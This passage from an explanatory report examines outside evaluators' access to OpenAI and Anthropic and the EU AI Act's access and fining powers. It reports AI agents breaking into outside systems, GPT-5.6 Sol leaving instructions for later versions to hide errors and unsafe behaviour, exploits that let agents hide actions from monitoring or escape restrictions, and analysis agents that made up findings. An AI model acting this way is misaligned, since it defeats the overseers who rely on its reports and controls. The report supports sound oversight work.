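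The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI supplied datasets at their request on several occasions. The transcripts did not show when an agent took each action, and OpenAI said that recovering those times would take too long. The investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they describe as forthcoming.

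The length of the material was a separate problem. Most transcripts ran to many millions of tokens, while a long novel has a few hundred thousand. The team gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the team did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, so one account made a plainly malicious act sound fairly innocent.

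GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have. They think human readers with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but could not have covered this much material in six days. OpenAI provided the model free of charge, and the team used about $400,000 worth of it. OpenAI also had to turn off the filters that block work on hacking, which had interfered with the analysis at first. The investigators thus relied on OpenAI for both the evidence and the model they used to read it.

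### What OpenAI removed, and why the authors accepted it

The two sides agreed at the outset that the report could broadly describe the investigation's scope and terms, and that OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. The private version contained over 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the authors paraphrased some of the others. Curly brackets mark the paraphrases, and other marks show where the authors were unsure what the agent meant.

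Paraphrasing probably does little harm for most of the seven questions. But the question about how the agents reasoned depends on their exact wording, and a reader cannot tell whether a paraphrase is milder or harsher than the original. OpenAI also removed some numbers, including how large a budget certain agents had, and some context on how it had trained and used its internal model. That context would have been a starting point for investigating how the behaviour arose.

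Where possible, the report uses wording agreed with OpenAI to describe what is missing. A statement on its first page says that, apart from the gaps noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The report's structure, emphasis and tone also changed in places after OpenAI's comments.

They explain in a footnote why they accepted this. METR depends on good relationships with companies, and they knew a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They say this affected their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their claims about the seven questions. The argument has some force, because OpenAI had no obligation to invite them and gave them far more data than it had first planned. But they don't specify in the footnote which decisions were affected, so readers can't correct for the effect.

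Critics doubt that an evaluator in this position can act as a check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) responds to Anthropic's plan to embed METR staff, but most of its objections apply to any access granted by agreement. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. Some of its staff have social ties to people at the companies that are close enough to disqualify an accountant from an audit. A company can also end the arrangement whenever it likes.

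The $400,000 of free computing is the weaker objection. It is small next to the $71 million in commitments that METR said in August 2026 it had raised over six months, and the team used the computing to read OpenAI's own records. The power to end the arrangement is harder to dismiss, because the authors say that concern about future access influenced how they wrote.

Giving evaluators this kind of access can also help a company learn about its own models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers tests in which Claude models broke into real systems after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Anthropic had used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January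 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

### Reading the reports behind the public reports

Outside reviewers can also check a company's own safety arguments. Anthropic publishes redacted reports arguing that the risk from its models is low, and has asked METR to review the fuller versions.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts and other internal material, answered written questions and made staff available for interviews. METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. A reviewer with both drafts can tell the public whether the redactions matter, which people who see only the redacted version can't judge.

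METR wrote two versions of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for the February version. In the March version, METR also judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. It found that Anthropic's report generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

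Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. In May, METR, which had seen non-public material, disagreed that Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). METR published both its original review and an updated one, which anticipated changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR could not compel these changes, but its review had apparently led Anthropic to revise its safety case.

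Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards, including monitoring of Claude's use inside the company, would probably limit the damage if some misalignment existed.

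METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced wider access for embedded evaluators. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it, a stronger power than the four companies had over the Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

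Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less credit to the safeguards or alignment training. The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

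The withheld examples therefore did not change the verdict, but they did change the reasons for it. If monitoring is weak, the argument rests mostly on the claim about capabilities, and each new model makes that claim harder to defend. Someone who read only the public version could reasonably have expected the safeguards to keep working as models improved.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR reviewed another part of the same report with much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, was part of a larger study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

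The evaluators saw data that included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff surveys and internal documents on research that AI had done by itself. METR's list, reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also mentions about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

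METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's view of what might slow progress changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was still not confident of that view at the end.

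The public saw much less than METR did. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could only disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and that important findings depended on the redacted material. The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

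That is a better reason than trade secrecy alone, but readers still have to take the result largely on trust. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who found the report was "missing too much". It also notes that one author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR disclosed this and now requires staff in that position to step aside. Later the same month OpenAI published its own study, with richer data, and found only a small speed-up on a similar measure. The difference may come from the companies or from the methods, and outsiders can't tell which without the evidence that Anthropic removed. thezvi, who praised Anthropic for allowing the study at all, suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

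## Do embedded evaluators get the access of an employee?

Until autumn 2026, outsiders working inside an AI company mostly came for a short visit or a single review, with the questions agreed beforehand. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not its rivals did (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. He cited banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

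Anthropic's pledge to outside evaluators meant office space, entry badges and company laptops, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*. Nolan (2026) described the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X the same day that employee-like access was "a great idea, and we will do the same", as quoted in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

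Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed terms by late November. Six METR employees at Anthropic have something close to the access Amodei described, but no embedded evaluator at OpenAI does.

### METR's place at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the exceptions: customer data, material under attorney-client privilege, and details of model architecture. The first two are ordinary exclusions for any visitor. Withholding architecture details could matter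 more, for instance if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

These terms belong to the highest of three tiers. Evaluators on the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly dispute. The third adds employee-like access, and METR is the only organisation on it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the first tier and is currently reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in the August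 risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. It is also in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

The position of Faculty, the AI business that leads Accenture's work as an embedded evaluator, is less clear. Anthropic announced the arrangement in September, before the two companies had settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. The work is to cover model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. In October Anthropic said that its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, and that it reserved the right to approve reports from firms new to the work. The first company to be called an embedded evaluator therefore probably still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

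Six people is also a small team for a company of thousands. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. He expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Krell sells security services and has no special knowledge of the arrangement, but the difference in numbers is hard to dispute. METR does gain the freedom to choose which documents to read, which the investigators who visited OpenAI in August did not have.

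### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It presented them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises from September, and did not mention Altman's pledge, as thezvi notes. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI called the access "deep" and said assessors would get some of the same internal resources as its own researchers.

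| Evaluator | Task | What it may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards notice? | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, monitoring systems, some staff | Six people for four months; agreed models, periods and questions only |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, of transcripts from training and testing, and of monitoring records | One training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still awaits an agreed scope |
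| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests after training good enough? | Selected released and unreleased models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, some staff | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Watching and debugging training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own tools | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

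Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, plans a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, on how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Of the four, only Goodfire has the task of analysing a model's internals. Its work also looks the least like oversight, because its findings go first to the people it is observing. thezvi compares it to contract work.

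METR is free to decide what to look for and to design its own experiments within its single training run, but Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi, calls the scope extremely narrow.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the most fully described. Apollo is looking for subversion, its term for a model's attempts to undermine the training and controls that keep it, or its successors, in line. OpenAI has already reported similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, which began leaving instructions during training for later versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

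Apollo gets records of reinforcement learning runs that include the model's reasoning, where available, and the rewards it received. Few outsiders have seen both together. If a model reasoned about deceiving its graders and scored well for it, Apollo could see this in the records but could not learn it by questioning the finished model.

OpenAI may withhold material if providing it is technically hard or a security risk, or to protect intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. That promise is difficult to check, because Apollo can't inspect what it doesn't receive, and intellectual property covers much of the information about training. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, and that Apollo must send any follow-up on confidential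 information through the company. In many cases OpenAI can also approve the members of an assessor's team.

Apollo does not consider this enough for an independent assessment. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo wants the access of an employee, including all relevant data, logs and documents, so that an assessment would still work if the developer tried to hide bad news. John Steidley of Palisade Research gives the example of a model that may do well on a test of shutdown resistance because the developer trained it to do well on that test. Evaluators can only find out whether this happened from the training data and logs.

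Unlike employees, the assessors also lack access to the company's Slack, where much of the informal discussion of problems presumably takes place. None of the four initial assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first job on Amodei's list. Transluce's planned work on release decisions would come closest.

### When an employee tells an evaluator something

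Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can use information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, called an attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently, for example from logs. If an engineer told Apollo that staff had switched off a monitor for part of a training run, Apollo could not publish this on the engineer's word alone. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

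The rule is sensible because an employee may misremember or know only part of the story, and a formal statement commits the company in a way that a remark in a meeting does not. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach relied on a similar statement from OpenAI, which attested that it had not redacted the agents' transcripts.

But both ways of confirming a statement depend on OpenAI, which decides whether to attest and holds the logs that would make an attestation unnecessary. A refusal is only weak evidence of a failure, since OpenAI might as easily be protecting a trade secret as hiding a failure. The rule works best for facts that leave plenty of records, and badly for things an employee might know but no file contains, such as a manager's decision to ignore a warning.

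How freely employees speak will also depend on what they think might happen to them. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the METR report on Hugging Face. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. The three say OpenAI's terms for outsiders make it easy for the company to keep things hidden, and they regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He wrote that he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

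The two accounts are compatible, since the researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule and still be right about the terms. thezvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but expects them to discourage other staff from talking to evaluators. Employees whom OpenAI has authorised to speak with Apollo have recently seen colleagues lose their jobs over information shared with outsiders.

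### The dispute over editorial control

Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October Reuters story in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic appeared to have softened its position by 8 October, and a week later it announced METR's terms.

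Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish, while it keeps the right to approve new evaluators' reports until they understand its models and have built a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

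The companies' main worry is that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. People who spoke to Reuters described proposals to have company employees watch embedded teams as they work and to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second proposal would be awkward for a field this small. METR has about 35 staff and agreements with both companies, and part of its value is that it has seen how several developers handle the same problem. Another person with knowledge of past dealings said that the information companies most want to protect is often what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

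From 21 July to 11 August, before either pledge, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and that the researchers used devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

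The terms have improved since then. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them. At Anthropic, METR can also say that a redaction was unjustified. But the companies still control the evidence. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, and Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most shaped METR's conclusions in its November study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. That study must have begun by August, so it may have run under older terms. But Anthropic counts information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and any study of research speed depends on that information, so even narrow redaction categories could still let the company remove a great deal.

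Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a reason to think that letting evaluators state their conclusions freely is a poor substitute for publishing the evidence. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for ordinary auditing. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models to game those tests. An evaluator's verdict therefore rests largely on judgment, which other researchers cannot improve on or turn into a standard unless they can see what it was based on.

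There are commercial reasons for secrecy, and some of the evidence could also help malicious users. Anthropic describes deep access for a few trusted evaluators as its answer to this problem. This compromise is reasonable for details such as the size of a training run, but weaker for evidence about how a model misbehaved, which has less commercial value and which outside researchers most need to study.

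### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic has said that an evaluator of frontier models needs financial and operational independence from the company, expertise, sufficient access and the freedom to publish. METR comes closest, since it accepts free use of the companies' models but no payment.

Faculty is in a different position because Anthropic will pay for its work directly. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Evaluators have argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses, a condition that Accenture does not meet. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are useful only if people trust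 their reports.

Goodfire's independence is also open to question, though for a different reason. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Given that refusal, Goodfire is not obviously under OpenAI's control, but it is reporting on a company that might buy it.

Refusing money also has drawbacks. A large consulting firm can supply far more staff than a nonprofit of 35, which matters if Krell is right that six people can't cover a frontier developer. Nonprofits that fund their own work depend on donors. None of the arrangements so far combines a large staff with financial independence.

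### How the terms compare with METR's proposal

METR has published a proposal for how developers could work with it to inform the public about the risk of losing control of AI. The proposal covers three questions, and the two companies have made different amounts of progress on each.

| METR's question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment: what do internal incidents show, and could training be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment? | METR reviewed the company's own risk report and now has employee-like access | METR studies one training run; Apollo studies training incentives and internal use |
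| Control: could agents inside the company get away with serious harm? | METR spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring | METR and Redwood did the same; a broader test awaits agreement |
| Research speed: how much is AI accelerating the company's progress? | METR studied this for 11 weeks, with heavy redactions | Not covered by the four agreements; OpenAI published its own figures |

In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI concedes that the scope on alignment is smaller than in METR's proposal, which envisages a broad survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face incident as an example. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in July METR called for outside experts to be allowed to run the models involved in such an incident and analyse their training data. A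 single training run may show how an unwanted behaviour starts, but not how common it is across the company's models. Anthropic's terms allow for more, and METR was already investigating the incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems.

On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, allow timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Both companies now largely accept the proposal on openness. But OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may meet and routes confidential follow-up through the company, which is hard to reconcile with private interviews.

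### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access but know that "it comes at a cost". The companies choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them again. METR and Redwood have admitted that fear of putting developers off influenced how they drafted the Hugging Face report.

The usual reply is that the alternative to voluntary access is no access, and the summer pilot at OpenAI is good evidence for this. In three weeks, two researchers with an escort and borrowed laptops found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to escape their restrictions and act with the user's full permissions. Nobody could have found these problems from the public product. OpenAI says it has patched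 the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators have not verified this.

METR has so far kept its place as an evaluator despite criticizing OpenAI and Anthropic. It published its account of the Hugging Face breach in August and the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with it in November. Five days after getting employee-like access at Anthropic, METR published a review that found Anthropic's case on misalignment inadequate, and Anthropic removed nothing from it. This is some evidence that an invited evaluator can criticize a company openly, but it doesn't show what METR chose to leave out. OpenAI also had other reasons to sign. It had made a commitment at the White House, and that week California sued it, describing the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If access depends on a company's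 need to look cooperative, it could shrink once the attention fades.

A company can also limit an evaluator's independence before any report is drafted, by refusing awkward questions when the scope is agreed. The evaluator may then write whatever it likes, but only about the questions the company accepted. Employee-like access differs most from OpenAI's pilots in this respect, because METR's team at Anthropic can follow a problem into an area that nobody listed in advance. For the same reason, a longer list of documents would not by itself make the OpenAI assessments independent.

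Anthropic can still end the arrangement, unlike the bank supervision Amodei compares it to. Bank supervisors work for a regulator, so a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings. Amodei's essay calls on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment.

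## What access can governments demand?

Unlike an invited evaluator, a government can insist on access, but only if a law gives it the power. European Union law, on paper, lets the EU demand access to frontier models, including their weights. In the United States, state laws on frontier AI require companies to publish documents and report certain incidents but do not let officials inspect a model. The two public bodies that have tested frontier models the longest, one American and one British, cannot compel companies to do anything.

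### Requests for documents

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply "general-purpose AI models", which include frontier models, to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, must also test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office on 2 August 2026.

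The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. But the Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to Articles 91, 92 and 101, which cover documents, access to models and fines.

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider for the documentation the Act already requires, and for any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider must reply. Its lawyers may do so on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for mistakes.

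"Any other information" could include training records, internal test results or logs of what agents did. This power is limited because the company assembles the reply. A regulator who asks for relevant transcripts has the same problem as the investigators of the Hugging Face breach, who at first saw only the 285 transcripts OpenAI had selected.

### Access to the model itself

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the information gathered under Article 91 is not enough to judge compliance, or when the office is investigating a systemic risk. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then request access to the model through an API (the interface software uses to send requests to a model) or by other technical means, "including source code".

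The Act does not explain what those other means are, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, does. Access may include the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs, which would presumably cover reading and changing activations. It may extend to every level of access the company gives its own employees. The company must not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum connection speeds.

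The Commission can also require a developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions and train its next model to do well on them.

No evaluator has received this much access by agreement. For example, METR's employee-like access at Anthropic excludes details of model architecture, which an order for source code would reveal. The regulation does limit the Commission to access that is appropriate to the aim of the evaluation. An official checking whether a chatbot refuses dangerous questions would struggle to justify demanding the weights.

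The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, bound by confidentiality. In judging an expert's independence, it must consider any contract the expert has had in the past 12 months with the company under evaluation or any other provider. METR and Apollo Research both have agreements with OpenAI. These agreements do not automatically bar them, but a company can file objections to an expert, and such an agreement would be an obvious reason to object. The evaluators who know frontier models best have mostly learned about them through contracts with the developers, so the Commission may have to choose between experienced evaluators and more independent ones.

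### The scientific panel

The AI Act also creates a panel of independent scientists to advise the AI Office. It has 60 members and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The panel cannot demand access itself, but it can ask the Commission to request information from a company if it needs the information for its work and gives reasons.

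The panel's stronger instrument is the "qualified alert". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel* explains that the panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, a simple majority of the members must agree, which means 31 votes on a panel of 60. An alert lets the Commission use its investigative powers on the matter but does not oblige it to. The panel needs evidence to form a suspicion, and for a model still inside a company, that evidence would probably have to come from a leak, a published report or the company.

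### How one request proceeds

The Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins have gone through the early stages of this procedure. The Commission's help pages for the Act call technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserve formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short. OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act, according to an earlier report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

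The next stage is a written request for information. The AI Office sent its first requests to model providers on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. He calls their title, "Simple request for information", misleading. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

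The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but in October its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in an interview reported in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the two American companies each received two requests and that the Commission had their replies on 24 November. It had asked how many incidents there were, whether any affected European organisations, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments.

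According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December or January. Its spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore used Article 91 but has not announced any use of Article 92.

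If it did, the AI Office would consult the Board, and the Commission would then adopt a decision that identified the model and the technical means of access and set a deadline. It could ask OpenAI for the internal research model behind most of the attack, the agents' instructions and the test environment. It could then run the experiment that Wijk and colleagues could not, changing the instructions to see whether the agents still attacked.

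A company that refused could be fined under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Before fining it, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

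Article 92 does not let officials log in or copy the model without the company's cooperation, so a company could pay the fine and refuse access. But the Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. In urgent cases, it can block a release before opening formal proceedings if it finds an infringement on initial examination. These powers are probably a greater threat than the fine to a company with many European customers.

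According to Mondaq, Article 75a lets the Commission inspect a company's premises and interview people to oversee AI systems that the company builds on its own model. These systems seem to include ChatGPT as a product. The provisions on models do not give the Commission an equivalent right of entry, although the implementing regulation's reference to "internal access" could lead to something similar.

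### Does the law cover a model in testing?

The access powers apply to companies that put models on the EU market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, and most ran on a model OpenAI had not released. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore says the case raises doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts are questioning how far the powers extend.

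Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say the rules do not cover the research, testing or development phase. But a Commission spokesperson told AFP that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, for example through a cyberattack (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, The New Indian Express).

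The Act can be read either way on whether its duties cover a model before release. Article 55 tells providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use, and that word would mean little if the Act ignored everything before release. The Act's exemption for work before release also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though its drafters had planned field trials in mind, not a test that escaped. But Article 55 applies to models on the market, and a company can argue that a research model it never meant to sell is a separate model that carries no duties.

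The Commission can get around this by treating the break-ins as evidence of poor risk assessment for the other models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell in the EU. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This would support a fine, but it is a weaker basis for demanding access to the research model, since Article 92 refers to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". Much of the concern about frontier models is about how companies use them before release, so a court ruling against the Commission on this point would make the access power much less useful.

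Staffing is a further limit. The unit that would carry out evaluations had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the whole AI Office has about 125. Benifei told AFP that this was nowhere near enough. Interpreting activations well is hard even for the company that built the model, so a right to the weights is of little use to an office without the people and computers to analyze them.

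### What the Code of Practice asks for

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed.

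The safety chapter asks signatories to have independent outside evaluators test models with systemic risk before release. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe and when the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, the company should give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company should not train on their queries or retaliate against them for testing in good faith.

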